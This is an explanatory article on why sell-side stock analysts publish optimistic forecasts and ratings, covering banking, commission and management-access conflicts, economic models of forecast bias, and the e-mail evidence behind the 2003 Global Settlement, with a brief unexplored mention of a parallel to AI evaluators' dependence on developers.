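# Stock analysts' optimism, access to company management and the 2003 Global Settlement, with the parallel to AI evaluators

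## What stock analysts do and who they depend on

Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and investment banks. Each follows a group of listed companies, usually in one industry, and publishes research that the firm sends to its clients. A typical report contains a forecast of the company's earnings per share, a recommendation (buy, hold or sell, though the wording varies by firm) and the analyst's reasoning. It often includes a price target, which is the price the analyst expects the share to reach. The "buy side" consists of the mutual funds, hedge funds, pension funds and other institutions that invest money and use this research.

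Readers want an analyst's candid judgement of a company. But the company supplies much of the information behind that judgement, decides whether its executives will take the analyst's calls, and may hire the analyst's employer to sell its new shares. After the internet-stock boom of the late 1990s collapsed, US regulators accused large banks of publishing ratings that their own analysts privately did not believe. Since then, economists have studied how much this dependence biases stock research in general.

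The case also interests people who study AI evaluation, because outside evaluators often depend on AI developers to let them test models before public release, much as analysts depend on companies for access to executives. Stock research offers decades of data on the effects of such dependence.

### What the ratings mean and who reads them

Buy-side analysts write only for the fund that employs them, and they do well when the fund does well. Independent analysts sell reports by subscription and are not affiliated with a bank. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, compared practice in a dozen countries and territories in its *Report on Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003). The report concentrated on the sell side, partly because sell-side research has the biggest effect on retail investors and small institutions.

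Analysts' reports can move share prices. Even a mention by a popular analyst can temporarily raise or lower a share's price when nothing about the business has changed, according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Large institutions read the same reports with more suspicion. IOSCO described some ratings as a kind of code, with private investors taking "hold" to mean "keep your shares" and institutions understanding it as a recommendation to sell. Outright "sell" ratings were very rare at the time. Investment Executive's *SEC warns against analyst conflicts of interest* reported a speech in which Laura Unger, then the SEC's acting chairwoman, cited research that put 99.1% of brokerage recommendations at "strong buy", "buy" or "hold".

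That number includes "hold" ratings along with buy ratings. If institutions were right to read "hold" as negative, analysts held more negative opinions than the ratings showed. Analysts can also stop covering a company to avoid publishing a negative report, which leaves no rating to count. Researchers therefore often use earnings forecasts, which they can compare with actual earnings.

### Who pays for the research

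Most readers of analysts' research never get a bill for it. Instead, an institution sends its trades to a broker whose research it values, and the commission pays for both the trading and the research. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), a financial research firm, put institutions' commissions on US share trades at just under $7 billion in 2025, 12% more than the year before. It is less clear how much of that paid for research. In a 2025 study of large Australian investors, the firm found that roughly half of the commission payments they reported went to research, though the American share may well differ.

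Institutions periodically score their brokers in "broker votes" and use the scores to decide where to send their commissions. In a survey by Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), sell-side analysts ranked these votes second among the factors that determine their pay, after industry knowledge.

Investment banking brings in larger sums. A bank earns fees for underwriting share issues (selling a company's new shares to investors) and for advising on mergers. IR Impact's *The bull market* (2001) traced the industry's turn towards this income to the 1990s, when discount brokers were on the rise. Analysts became part of the sales effort, vetting prospective clients, attending bankers' pitch meetings and, in some countries, joining the road shows that market new shares to institutions. IR Impact reported what it called anecdotal evidence that companies chose banks more for their star analysts than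 for their skill at share issues. IOSCO's regulators also observed that an analyst's reputation could win a deal.

In *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC chairman Donaldson (2003) told a Senate committee what his staff had found at the largest full-service firms. Many paid their analysts largely according to the investment-banking unit's profits, and at some, bankers helped to evaluate the analysts. One jurisdiction, which IOSCO did not name, reported that up to 90% of an analyst's bonus could depend on banking transactions. That was the top of the range, but in a few places analysts received almost all their pay as fixed salaries.

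Brokers also earn money by arranging meetings between investors and company executives, a service known as corporate access. Investors often pay for it out of the same commissions and budgets that pay for the reports, which makes its price hard to isolate. Substantive Research, which sells data on research pricing, surveyed spending from 2022 to 2025. It argued that British and EU fund managers, who now spend significantly less on research than American ones, struggle to compete for both investment ideas and corporate access. An analyst on bad terms with a company's management has less corporate access to offer, so a quarrel with one finance director can cost the broker revenue from many clients.

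### Three pressures towards optimism

A company is unlikely to choose an underwriter whose analyst dislikes its shares, and it may take its next deal elsewhere if its current underwriter's analyst publishes an unfavourable report. Economists call an analyst "affiliated" when the analyst's employer has investment-banking business with the company covered, but a bank that only hopes to win a company's business has much the same reason to please it. Regulators can address this pressure within the bank by forbidding bankers to set analysts' pay, supervise them or edit their drafts.

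Trading commissions create a different incentive, because a report earns commission only if somebody trades on it. Any client with spare cash can act on a "buy", but a "sell" is useful mainly to clients who already own the share and the few who sell short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less). Optimistic reports therefore tend to produce more trades, even at a broker with no investment bank. Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, concluded that conflicts from brokerage appear to shape analysts' forecasts more than earlier work had recognised.

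Commissions can also discipline analysts, because an institution that loses money on bad advice can give the analyst a lower rating and trade through another broker. Ljungqvist and colleagues therefore argued in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* that analysts give in less to banking or brokerage pressure on stocks that institutions watch closely, and they tested this on recommendations from 1994 to 2000. Reducing the pressure to generate trades would require changing how investors pay for research, for instance by pricing it separately from trading.

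Analysts also depend on management access, the chance to question or meet executives. Analysts told Brown and colleagues that private phone calls were the most useful form of contact with senior management, and that strong relationships with management were fundamental to their success. Companies can exploit this dependence. IOSCO reported that companies in some countries acknowledged they would deny access to an analyst who issued a negative report. Such a refusal to take calls, answer questions or hold meetings is a freeze-out. In the 1990s, according to IR Impact, "positive" analysts got into senior executives' offices and sometimes came away with important information that the public did not have.

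An analyst can fear losing access to a company's management even if her firm has no investment bank or trading desk. For example, an independent analyst who lives on subscriptions may fear it if her subscribers value what management tells her. A remedy has to bind the company, since the company decides which analysts it talks to.

Regulators have listed other conflicts. Analysts may own shares in the companies they cover, the bank that employs them may have lent those companies money, and a large client with a big holding may pressure them not to downgrade the stock.

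All three main pressures encourage optimism, so an optimistic report reveals little about its cause. A bank's analyst might rate a client's stock "buy" to help the bankers, to generate trading, to keep her access to the finance director, or because she thinks well of the company. The SEC cautions in its guide that a conflict of interest does not by itself make a recommendation wrong.

The cause of analysts' optimism matters because each remedy addresses only one pressure. Separating analysts from bankers doesn't reduce a broker's interest in generating trades or make a company return a critic's calls. Paying for research separately would not stop a bank from tying bonuses to deals. *Sell-Side Research*, a proposal for modest reform by the London consultancy Z/Yen, therefore has one measure for each pressure. Brokers and investors would disclose all their commission contracts. Brokers would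 publish their balance of buy, hold and sell ratings both for all the stocks they cover and for corporate clients alone. Managements that cut off analysts with unfavourable views would be named and shamed.

Researchers can detect the effect of banking ties by comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts. But if both groups fear losing access to management, both will shade their forecasts upwards, and the comparison will not reveal this shared bias, however large it is.

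### How researchers measure optimism

Forecast bias is the average amount by which forecast earnings exceed actual earnings. Suppose an analyst forecasts that a company will earn $1.10 per share, the company then reports $1.00, and the share price is $20:

- forecast error = $1.10 − $1.00 = $0.10
- error relative to price = $0.10 ÷ $20 = 0.5%

If this were the analyst's average error, the bias would be 10 cents a share, or 0.5% of price. A positive figure means optimism and a negative one pessimism. (Some studies subtract the other way round, so that optimism comes out negative.)

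Dividing the forecast error by the share price makes companies comparable. A ten-cent miss is large for a $20 share, at 0.5% of the price, but small for a $200 share, at 0.05%. Dividing by earnings, though seemingly more natural, gives a huge ratio when earnings are close to zero and a meaningless one when they are negative.

Bias is also different from inaccuracy. An analyst whose forecasts are 10 cents too high for one company and 10 cents too low for another has an average error of zero and so no bias, but misses by 10 cents each time. An analyst whose forecasts are always 3 cents too high is biased but far more accurate. An investor who knew about the 3-cent bias could subtract it, but could not correct 10-cent errors whose direction was unpredictable.

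Analysts' forecasts can be too optimistic on average for reasons other than dependence. An unexpected recession will make almost every forecast for that year look too high, and analysts may choose to cover companies they admire. To trace optimism to dependence, a researcher has to show that the two vary together, for example that optimism is greater where the analyst's employer has a banking deal, or that it shrinks when a rule removes the dependence.

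Recommendations can't be checked as directly, because companies don't report an "actual" rating. Researchers often compare each analyst's recommendation with the average of other analysts' recommendations on the same share, as Ljungqvist and colleagues did. This shows which analysts are more optimistic than their peers, but it can't detect optimism that all the analysts share.

### The main rules and their dates

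US regulators dealt first with access to management, then with banking pressure. None of the measures below ended payment for research through trading commissions.

- 23 October 2000: Regulation FD takes effect. This SEC rule restricts selective disclosure, in which a company gives important information to some market participants before the public.
- 10 May 2002: The SEC approves new rules on analysts' conflicts from the New York Stock Exchange and from NASD, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. NASD's version is Rule 2711.
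- 28 April 2003: Federal and state regulators bring charges against ten large firms over biased research and settle with them the same day, in the Global Settlement. Two more banks join in 2004.
- 2015: FINRA, NASD's successor, replaces Rule 2711 with Rule 2241. The new rule covers the settlement's surviving banks and over 250 other firms, by the count of FINRA's president, Cook, in *Time to Move On*.
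- December 2025: The settlement's remaining restrictions end. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) announced the agency's consent on 5 December, and the court order in NYU Law's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2025), an entry in a database of enforcement cases, followed on 16 December.

Rule 2241 may change. FINRA (2026) has put streamlining its research rules on its policy agenda. It held a roundtable on them in January 2026 and is still gathering views.

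## Models of why an accurate analyst might still be biased

Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that when analysts depend on management for information, their most accurate forecast may be an optimistic one, so even an analyst who cared only about accuracy could be biased. If a company tells more to analysts who forecast generously, a little optimism can get an analyst information that improves her accuracy more than the optimism reduces it.

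### How optimism can reduce error

Lim assumed that analysts want a small squared error, which makes a 10-cent miss four times as bad as a 5-cent miss. Krause's (2024) teaching slides from the University of Bath, *Financial analyst access to company information*, derive the same trade-off for share-price forecasts. For earnings, the trade-off works as follows.

Suppose that, given everything she knows, the analyst honestly expects earnings of m. She publishes the forecast F = m + b, where b is the optimism she adds. If actual earnings are A, her expected squared error is

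E[(F − A)²] = b² + σ²

Here σ² is the variance of actual earnings around her honest estimate, so it measures what she still doesn't know. (There is no cross term, because the honest estimate is right on average.)

If her information did not depend on b, σ² would be constant and she would do best with b = 0. In the model, however, the company gives more information to more optimistic analysts, so σ² falls as b rises. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

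2b + dσ²/db = 0, so b = −½ × dσ²/db

Since σ² falls as the bias b rises, the best b is above zero. Some optimism lowers the total squared error because a small bias adds little once squared. Going from 0 to 1 cent of bias adds 1 to the squared error, while going from 5 to 6 cents adds 11.

In Krause's formula, analysts add more optimism when companies reward it more generously. For a given reward, they also add more when the company is harder to value from public information, because private information is then worth more. (Krause's own commentary has greater uncertainty lowering the bias, which contradicts his formula.)

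### A worked example

As an invented example, let σ²(b) = 100 − 8b, in squared cents. An unbiased analyst then has an expected squared error of 100, or a typical miss of 10 cents. Each cent of optimism brings the analyst enough information to reduce the variance by 8.

| Optimism added, b (cents) | Cost of the bias, b² | Remaining uncertainty, 100 − 8b | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
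| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| 4 | 16 | 68 | 84 |
| 6 | 36 | 52 | 88 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The analyst does best by adding 4 cents, which brings her error down to 84. Any bias between 0 and 8 cents gives her a smaller error than an unbiased rival.

A reader who knows about the 4 cents can subtract them, which leaves an error of only 68. He then benefits from the private information without the bias the analyst added to get it. He would even prefer a more optimistic analyst, as long as he knew exactly how much to subtract.

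### Which readers lose

A reader who takes the forecast at face value faces an error of 84, which is still better than 100. Krause concludes that the bias is optimal for investors too. He is right if the standard is squared error, but investors also care about the direction of the errors. An unbiased analyst's mistakes lead her readers to overvalue some shares and undervalue others, and over many purchases these mistakes tend to cancel out, while a constant 4-cent bias does not. An investor who values shares at 20 times earnings will on average overvalue them by 80 cents, and better-informed sellers can profit from that.

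Correcting for the bias takes data on the analyst's past errors. In the example, these errors scatter by about 8 cents around their average, so the average of four of them is still uncertain by about 4 cents, as much as the bias itself. An institution with a database of forecasts can estimate the bias much more precisely than a private investor with one report.

Trading data suggest a similar divide. *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions* (Mehran and Stulz, 2006), a research survey, describes a study by Malmendier and Shanthikumar of trading on the days when analysts issued recommendations. Large traders, mostly institutions, bought on "strong buy" but not on "buy", and sold on "hold". Small traders bought on both "buy" and "strong buy". The study covers ratings, not earnings forecasts, but it supports the view that small investors bear most of the cost of optimism.

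### If companies can no longer inform analysts privately

Suppose a rule stops companies from giving favoured analysts any extra information. Optimism then doesn't help an analyst learn more, so σ² no longer depends on b, and the best b is zero.

The rule's effect on accuracy depends on how the company responds. If the company stops talking, every analyst's error rises to 100. If it publishes everything that favoured analysts used to hear, the error falls to 68. If it publishes enough to close half the gap between those two figures, the error stays at 84, its level before the rule. A test of Lim's model therefore has to measure bias, which should fall in all three cases, because accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same.

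In this example, readers who already corrected for the bias gain nothing from the rule. Their error stays at 68 if the company publishes and rises to 100 if it doesn't. Readers who took forecasts at face value stop overvaluing shares in either case, but their errors are larger if the company doesn't publish.

The prediction also depends on information being the only thing management can offer. A finance director who is not allowed to reveal anything new can still agree to meet one analyst's clients and refuse to meet another's.

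### Why access must be scarce

The analyst in Lim's model cares about the size of her own error, but employers also compare analysts with each other. Mehran and Stulz cite evidence that analysts are more likely to leave their jobs when their accuracy declines relative to their peers'. An analyst therefore benefits most from access when her rivals lack it. If a finance director takes every analyst's call regardless of what they have written, access gives no analyst an advantage over the others, so none has a reason to flatter him.

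A company can still keep all its analysts optimistic by threatening to exclude critics. Suppose every analyst adds 4 cents to her forecast and gets the private information. All have an error of 84, so their optimism gives none of them an advantage over the others. But if one went back to honest forecasts, she would lose her access and her error would rise to 100, making her less accurate than the rest.

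Mehran and Stulz describe a similar trap among banks. Each bank pushes its analysts to be optimistic about clients, but none gains market share because they all do it, and readers discount the research. They suggest that banks might need regulators to coordinate their escape. The equivalent remedy for management access would be to stop the company from excluding critics.

### What if managers want low forecasts?

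The model assumes that managers like high forecasts. Eames and Glover (2017), in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, dispute this for forecasts made shortly before results, when managers prefer forecasts they can beat. Lim found that less predictable earnings go with more optimistic forecasts. Eames and Glover reproduced this for the period he studied, 1984 to 1996, but not for later years.

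The same algebra applies if pessimism gets the analyst more information, but the best b is then negative. Ke and Yu (2006) studied a pattern that would please management at both stages, with optimistic forecasts early in the period and pessimistic ones just before the results. A researcher who averaged the two could find no bias in an analyst who had tried to please management throughout.

### Rival explanations

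Banking pressure rewards optimism with fees and bonuses rather than information. If it causes the bias, affiliated analysts should be the most optimistic, and should remain so after a ban on private disclosure. It is less certain that their forecasts will be worse, because, as Mehran and Stulz point out, analysts who help with a deal learn about the company, which may improve their later forecasts. If the bias comes from the wish to generate trading, analysts should be more optimistic about shares that are expensive to sell short.

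Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann (2008), in *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?*, combined such pressures in a model where the analyst loses more by forecasting too low than too high. Her best forecast is m + ψσ²/2, where m is the earnings she expects, σ is the standard deviation around m, and ψ measures how unequal the losses are. She therefore adds more to her forecast when she is less certain, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the bias.

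Uncertainty shrinks as the results approach, so the bias should shrink too. For companies in the Dow Jones index, Aiolfi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of forecast errors fell from 12 cents a share one year before the results to under 3 cents one month before, while the upward bias vanished or turned slightly negative. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) also found, in more recent data, a persistent upward bias that shrinks as the announcement nears. Aiolfi and colleagues argue that irrational analysts would show no such regular decline. That seems too strong, since quarterly results would gradually correct an over-optimistic analyst too. The decline also fits Lim's model, because private information is worth less when little uncertainty remains. The two models do differ on how optimism affects accuracy, since it makes forecasts more accurate in Lim's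 model and less accurate in that of Aiolfi and colleagues.

Forecasts can look biased even when nobody has a conflict of interest. Basu and Markov (2003), in *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, argue that analysts minimise their absolute error rather than their squared error, which makes the median outcome the best forecast. Suppose a company earns $1.10 a share in nine years out of ten and $0.10 in the tenth. The median is $1.10 but the average is $1.00, so an honest analyst who forecasts the median will be 10 cents too high on average. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* describes this explanation, which requires earnings to be skewed and predicts optimism mainly at companies with occasional very bad years.

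Selection can also make the average forecast optimistic even when every analyst is sincere. If five analysts expect a company to earn 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 cents, and the two most pessimistic stop covering it, the remaining forecasts average 110. If the company then earns 100, that average is 10 cents too high. If selection is the cause, optimism should be greater where analysts disagree more, and a ban on private disclosure would not remove it.

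Selection can also make analysts look as if they are responding to banking pressure. Companies avoid underwriters whose analysts dislike their shares, so the banks that win business will tend to have analysts who were already optimistic. Mehran and Stulz report that Bajari and Krainer, after allowing for selection, found no significant effect of banking conflicts on recommendations for large Nasdaq companies from 1998 to 2003. But selection can itself introduce bias, since some analysts drop a company to avoid criticising it.

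Analysts may also come to overrate the companies they follow. If so, people with nothing to gain should be optimistic too, and there is some evidence that they are. Mehran and Stulz cite an experiment in which people with no incentive to be optimistic made forecasts that were too high after seeing a series of past earnings. They also cite studies that found optimism among buy-side analysts.

*Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) proposes a more specific theory. In this theory, analysts enjoy expecting to be right, so they persuade themselves that their information is more precise than it is. They do this less when mistakes soon come to light, as with next year's earnings, and more when results are slow or hard to check, as with capital spending. The theory predicts that analysts will overreact to news about capital spending but not to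 news about earnings, and forecasts from 2007 to 2025 fit that prediction. When analysts raised an earnings forecast by 10 cents, actual earnings tended to exceed the new forecast by about 0.6 cents. When they raised a capital-spending forecast by $10 million, actual spending tended to fall short of the new forecast by about $0.7 million.

This kind of wishful thinking is about the analyst's own information, not the company's prospects. It makes forecasts move too far both up and down, so they need not be too high on average. In the same data, one-year earnings forecasts were too high by only 0.03% of the share price, or 0.6 cents on a $20 share. However, Banerjee and colleagues had removed extreme observations, which may have included the cases where earnings fell furthest short of forecasts.

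Mest and Plummer (2003), in *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, tested whether analysts are more optimistic about the figures that managers care about most. They found more optimism in earnings forecasts than in sales forecasts, as the access model predicts. This counts against the explanation that analysts are optimistic about everything, but it doesn't distinguish the access motive from the banking motive, because a bank seeking a company's business would also want optimistic earnings forecasts.

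### When reputation restrains bias

An analyst who would write anything to win a deal would soon have no readers, and would then be no use to the bankers. Mehran and Stulz conclude that a sufficiently extreme conflict of interest is self-defeating, provided that readers recognise it. When the conflict is less extreme, an analyst with a valuable reputation will resist pressure if readers would notice the bias and the damage to that reputation would outlast the reward.

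Concern for her reputation won't keep an analyst from bias when the immediate reward outweighs the damage to that reputation. Mehran and Stulz think this is most likely in unusual periods that investors do not recognise as unusual. In a share boom, for example, underwriting is very profitable. An analyst who expects the boom to end, while her readers do not, may do best to publish biased reports while the rewards are high, even if this damages her reputation. If readers understood her position, they would discount her reports, and the bankers would have little reason to pay for them.

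The evidence is mixed. The survey cites work by Fang and Yasuda covering 1983 to 2002, which found that analysts named to *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual All-American team stayed accurate in hot markets while other analysts became less accurate. The All-Americans may have resisted pressure, or they may just have been better analysts. The survey also reports Hong and Kubik's finding that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that among equally accurate analysts the optimistic ones did better. Reputation also depends on a reliable record. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston found that analysts' names had disappeared from thousands of old recommendations in a major database, most likely because the analysts themselves had prompted the removal. These recommendations had performed poorly, yet the analysts who made them went on to have better careers than their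 peers.

Mehran and Stulz judged that most studies did not find that banking conflicts had systematically and persistently harmed the users of research. They distinguished this harm from bias, since readers may see through biased research. Their conclusion concerns banking ties, where a reputation for accuracy discourages an analyst from distorting her forecasts for a banker. In Lim's model, where analysts depend on access to management, the same reputation encourages her to add optimism, because up to a point (4 cents in the example) the optimism improves her record.

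## What the investigators found and what the 2003 settlement required

Private e-mails can sometimes show whether an analyst believed an optimistic rating, which forecasts and share prices alone cannot. In 2002 and 2003 US regulators published messages in which analysts at some of the largest banks contradicted their own ratings or complained about what bankers expected of them.

### From examinations to a settlement

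The SEC's staff began investigating analysts' conflicts of interest in the summer of 1999. Donaldson recalled that analysts had become television celebrities and were not telling viewers about those conflicts. The staff then examined the largest full-service firms and, in the summer of 2001, told a House subcommittee that some firms did not always know whether their analysts owned shares in the companies they wrote about. That autumn the SEC asked NASD and the New York Stock Exchange to write new rules.

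On 8 April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, began a court action under the Martin Act, the state's securities-fraud law, against Merrill Lynch, its senior internet analyst Henry Blodget and several of Blodget's colleagues. He alleged that Merrill's ratings of internet shares since late 1999 had not reflected the analysts' true opinions, and he filed dozens of exhibits, including internal e-mails. On 25 April the SEC announced a formal inquiry, which it ran jointly with Spitzer, the other states, NASD and the stock exchange.

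Merrill settled with Spitzer on 21 May 2002, agreeing to pay $100 million, stop linking analysts' pay to investment banking and accept a monitor. It apologised but admitted no wrongdoing. A legal source told IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* that Spitzer would have capped the payment at $50 million in return for a public admission. Merrill had a reason to pay more, because investors were suing it and could not use a settlement as evidence unless it contained an admission.

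Other states also investigated. Massachusetts led the investigation of Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB) and, according to Swissinfo's *Massachusetts files charges against CSFB* (2002), filed a complaint against the bank in October 2002. That month the federal and state regulators agreed to conclude their investigations together, and on 20 December they announced an agreement in principle with the banks.

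The final settlement came on 28 April 2003 and covered ten firms and two individuals, Blodget and Jack Grubman, the telecommunications analyst at Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney. A federal judge, William Pauley, approved it on 31 October after making some changes. One change removed a further conflict of interest, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. An affiliate of one of the defendants earned fees from managing the court accounts that were due to hold the money, so the parties agreed to use the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead.

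The SEC's *Spotlight on The Global Research Analyst Settlement* dates the settlements with Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners to 26 August 2004. These brought the number of sanctioned banks to twelve. The SEC's *Complaint* against Thomas Weisel covers July 1999 to 2001 and makes the same central allegation, that bankers had inappropriate influence over analysts.

### Merrill Lynch's internet ratings

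Merrill gave each share two ratings, one for the next twelve months and one for the longer term. A 1 ("buy") meant the analyst expected a gain of more than 20%, a 2 ("accumulate") a gain of 10–20%, and a 3 ("neutral") anything between a 10% fall and a 10% gain. A share rated "3-1" was therefore neutral for the next twelve months and a buy for the longer term. Ratings of 4 and 5 were negative, and Blodget gave no internet share either rating from 1999 to 2001. A junior analyst told one banking client that "we don't cover anything below a 3."

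The SEC accused Blodget personally of fraud over one company, the internet advertising business GoTo.com. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him, Merrill won the job of raising money for GoTo's European subsidiary in September 2000 and started covering GoTo in connection with that job. In November Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion of the share. The junior analyst replied that there was no reason to own it and that "we are losing people money and I don't like it." The analyst also said of the rating that "without banking this would be a 3-2."

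In January 2001 one of the bankers wrote that they doubted anybody wanted coverage of GoTo to begin at 3-2. A week later Blodget began it at 3-1. The same day, an institutional client asked him what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees, and he answered "nothin." The junior analyst thought the banking relationship had raised the long-term rating by one step.

In May 2001, GoTo told Merrill that it was leaning towards another underwriter for its next share offering. A few hours after a banker complained about this internally, an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade, and he approved it with an obscenity about GoTo. He published it on 6 June, the morning GoTo named its underwriters and left Merrill out. The stated reason was that the shares had become expensive. Their price had doubled since April, but Merrill had called them attractive at about the same price on 22 and 23 May.

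For six other companies, the SEC set Blodget's published ratings beside his private remarks:

| Company | Published rating | Blodget in private |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSpace | 1-1, and on Merrill's "Favored 15" list | "piece of junk" (October 2000) |
| Internet Capital Group | 2-1 | "Going to 5", with the share at $12–15 (October 2000) |
| 24/7 Media | 2-2 | agreed that a key product was a "pos", short for "piece of shit" (October 2000) |
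| LifeMinders | 2-1 | "I can't believe what a POS that thing is" (December 2000) |
| Excite@Home | 2-2 | "as a standalone business, it's falling apart" (January 2001) |
| Homestore.com | 1-1 | "overdone" after a strong run (May 2001) |

The LifeMinders remark is more damning than the one about 24/7, because Blodget repeated the 2-1 rating less than three weeks after that e-mail. "Overdone" referred to the price of 24/7's shares, which had just risen, and any praise he had given the company's product was compatible with doubts about it.

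Henry Hu, a law professor who had read Spitzer's affidavit, told the Los Angeles Times (*Brokers May Face More Suits Amid Probe*) that he was taken aback by the gap between the private and public statements, unless the private ones had been taken completely out of context. For InfoSpace, the context softens the quotation a little. Blodget wrote "piece of junk" after seeing a news article that mocked the company's annual report. Later that morning he heard that the report was better than the article suggested, and he wrote that he would still love to cut the price target to about $30. InfoSpace was then trading in the $20s, so he may still have expected the share to rise, perhaps by enough for a "buy" on Merrill's scale, but his clients had a target of $100.

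People within the firm knew about his team's work for the bankers. In March 1999, weeks after joining Merrill, he described his schedule for the week as "85% banking, 15% research." When research managers later asked analysts to list their contributions to investment banking, he named more than 52 completed or potential deals and put the revenue at about $115 million for the year to November 2000.

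### Salomon and the telecommunications companies

Grubman was the most prominent telecommunications analyst on Wall Street. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Salomon Smith Barney, the companies he covered paid the bank more than $790 million in investment-banking fees from 1999 to 2001, and the bank paid him more than $48 million.

On 21 February 2001, Grubman's team at Salomon published a note repeating a "buy" rating on Focal Communications, a telecommunications company that had never made a profit and had paid Salomon about $11.8 million in banking fees. The note set a target price of $30, roughly twice the market price, but Focal apparently complained about it. Grubman e-mailed two bankers that if he heard any more from the company, he would give the stock its "proper rating", which was "underperform", and that Salomon was losing credibility "because we support pigs like Focal."

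This e-mail alone would be weak evidence of his considered opinion, because people exaggerate when they are angry. But two months later, after Winstar, another company he covered, declared bankruptcy on 18 April 2001, he wrote that six similar companies, including Focal, "must not remain buys." The head of investment banking then told him not to downgrade them, because doing so would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman cut their target prices but left all six at "buy". He downgraded the first in June and the last two in November, each only to "neutral".

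He told the head of US research in an e-mail that he had wanted to downgrade the banking clients months earlier "but got huge pushback from banking." The Focal case is stronger than most of the others because the e-mails record the analyst's opinion, the bankers' objection and the unchanged rating.

Grubman denied wrongdoing. When Salomon paid $5 million to settle NASD's charges over its research on Winstar, his lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (*Salomon to Pay $5 Million to Settle Grubman Allegations*) that Grubman's published views were honestly held and matched those of most other analysts. The lawyer also said that Salomon's compliance department had barred Grubman from downgrading Winstar in early April. That other analysts agreed with him is a weak defence if their employers wanted business from the same companies.

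A document covering the whole firm shows that Salomon had 1,179 share ratings outstanding in January 2001, of which none was "sell" and one was "underperform". That count measures how rare negative ratings were at Salomon, which no selection of e-mails could do. The head of research wrote in his notes that the American ratings were "ridiculous on face". A research manager explained in an e-mail that "neutral" was a way of telling customers to stay out of a share, and that any lower rating would antagonise company managements and the institutions that held the share. The manager's explanation therefore involved more than banking fees.

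Trading commissions mattered too. At the end of 2000, investment bankers ranked Grubman first among Salomon's analysts, while the brokers who served private clients ranked him last. He wrote that he was not worried. He had asked the head of research whether Sanford Weill, then head of Citigroup, liked the $300 million in trading commissions and $400 million in banking revenue that Grubman credited to himself.

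Weill, who sat on AT&T's board, asked Grubman to take a "fresh look" at the company, which Grubman had long rated neutral. During that review, Grubman asked Weill to help get Grubman's children into a selective New York preschool. Grubman upgraded AT&T to "buy" in November 1999, the preschool admitted the children, and Weill arranged for Citigroup to pledge the school $1 million. AT&T then made Salomon a lead underwriter of a huge share offering, which earned the bank $63 million. The SEC charged Salomon with failing to disclose Grubman's conflict of interest, but did not include the AT&T upgrade among the reports it called fraudulent.

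### The "unwritten rules" at CSFB

In May 2001 an analyst at CSFB sent the head of technology research an e-mail about "Unwritten Rules for Tech Research", setting out what he thought the bankers required. The SEC's *Complaint* against the bank quotes the e-mail at length. The Los Angeles Times (2002) named the analyst as Erach Desai, who covered software companies.

Desai had learned the first rule in 1998, after downgrading a company. A banker told him, "if you can't say something positive, don't say anything at all." He learned the second after publishing cautious comments about another company in 1999. Its chief executive swore at the banker and said the company would never do business with CSFB, and the banker asked Desai why he couldn't go along with the other analysts.

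Desai then applied both rules to Synopsys, a company he rated "strong buy". He suspected it was about to lower its forecasts and wanted to cut his rating to "buy", but the bankers thought this might lose CSFB future business. He left the rating alone and "successfully managed not to annoy the company, or banking." Desai was complaining to his boss, so he had reasons to blame other people for his record, but his admission reflected badly on him too, and he described the same demand from bankers on three occasions.

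CSFB's pay arrangements gave analysts a financial stake in banking deals. Outside technology, an analyst could earn up to 3% of the net revenue from a deal, capped at $250,000. In the Technology Group, half of the revenue from technology banking, less some expenses, went into the bonus pool. Senior analysts there commonly had salaries of $100,000 to $250,000 and bonuses of $5 million to $10 million or more.

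Some CSFB analysts kept their ratings high while telling large clients what they really thought. One advised a colleague to ask about the "Agilent Two-Step", named after a technology company, in which the written rating was "buy" but "verbally everyone knows your position." "Everyone" meant the institutions that talked to the analyst. Private investors had only the rating, which fits the evidence that small traders bought on "buy" recommendations when large traders didn't.

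The SEC also alleged that technology analysts showed companies their draft reports and proposed ratings, partly to stay on good terms with them. In October 1999 one analyst deferred directly to Razorfish, an internet consultancy, by asking its chief executive, with no banker involved, whether to upgrade the company immediately or wait.

Companies could also depend on analysts, because they wanted research coverage. When Aether Systems offered CSFB a junior role in a share offering in January 2000, Frank Quattrone, who ran the Technology Group, told his bankers and analysts that the agreed response was "books or walk and drop coverage," meaning that CSFB would run the offering or stop publishing research on the company.

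### Enron and John Olson

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, withheld banking business from Merrill Lynch because it disliked the firm's analyst, John Olson, who was sceptical of the company. In April 1998 two Merrill executives wrote a memo telling the firm's president, Herb Allison, that Enron had kept Merrill out of a large share offering. They wrote that the decision was "based solely on the research issue" and that Enron meant it to show how "viscerally" its management felt. Levin (2002) quoted the memo at a Senate hearing on Enron's banks, in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin, Chairman*.

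Olson left Merrill that August under pressure, according to newspaper reports summarised by CNN/Money (2002). His successor raised Enron from the equivalent of "neutral" to "buy". Another memo, from January 1999, included thanks to Allison for calling Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the "difficult relationship in Research", and a projection of about $45 million in additional fees.

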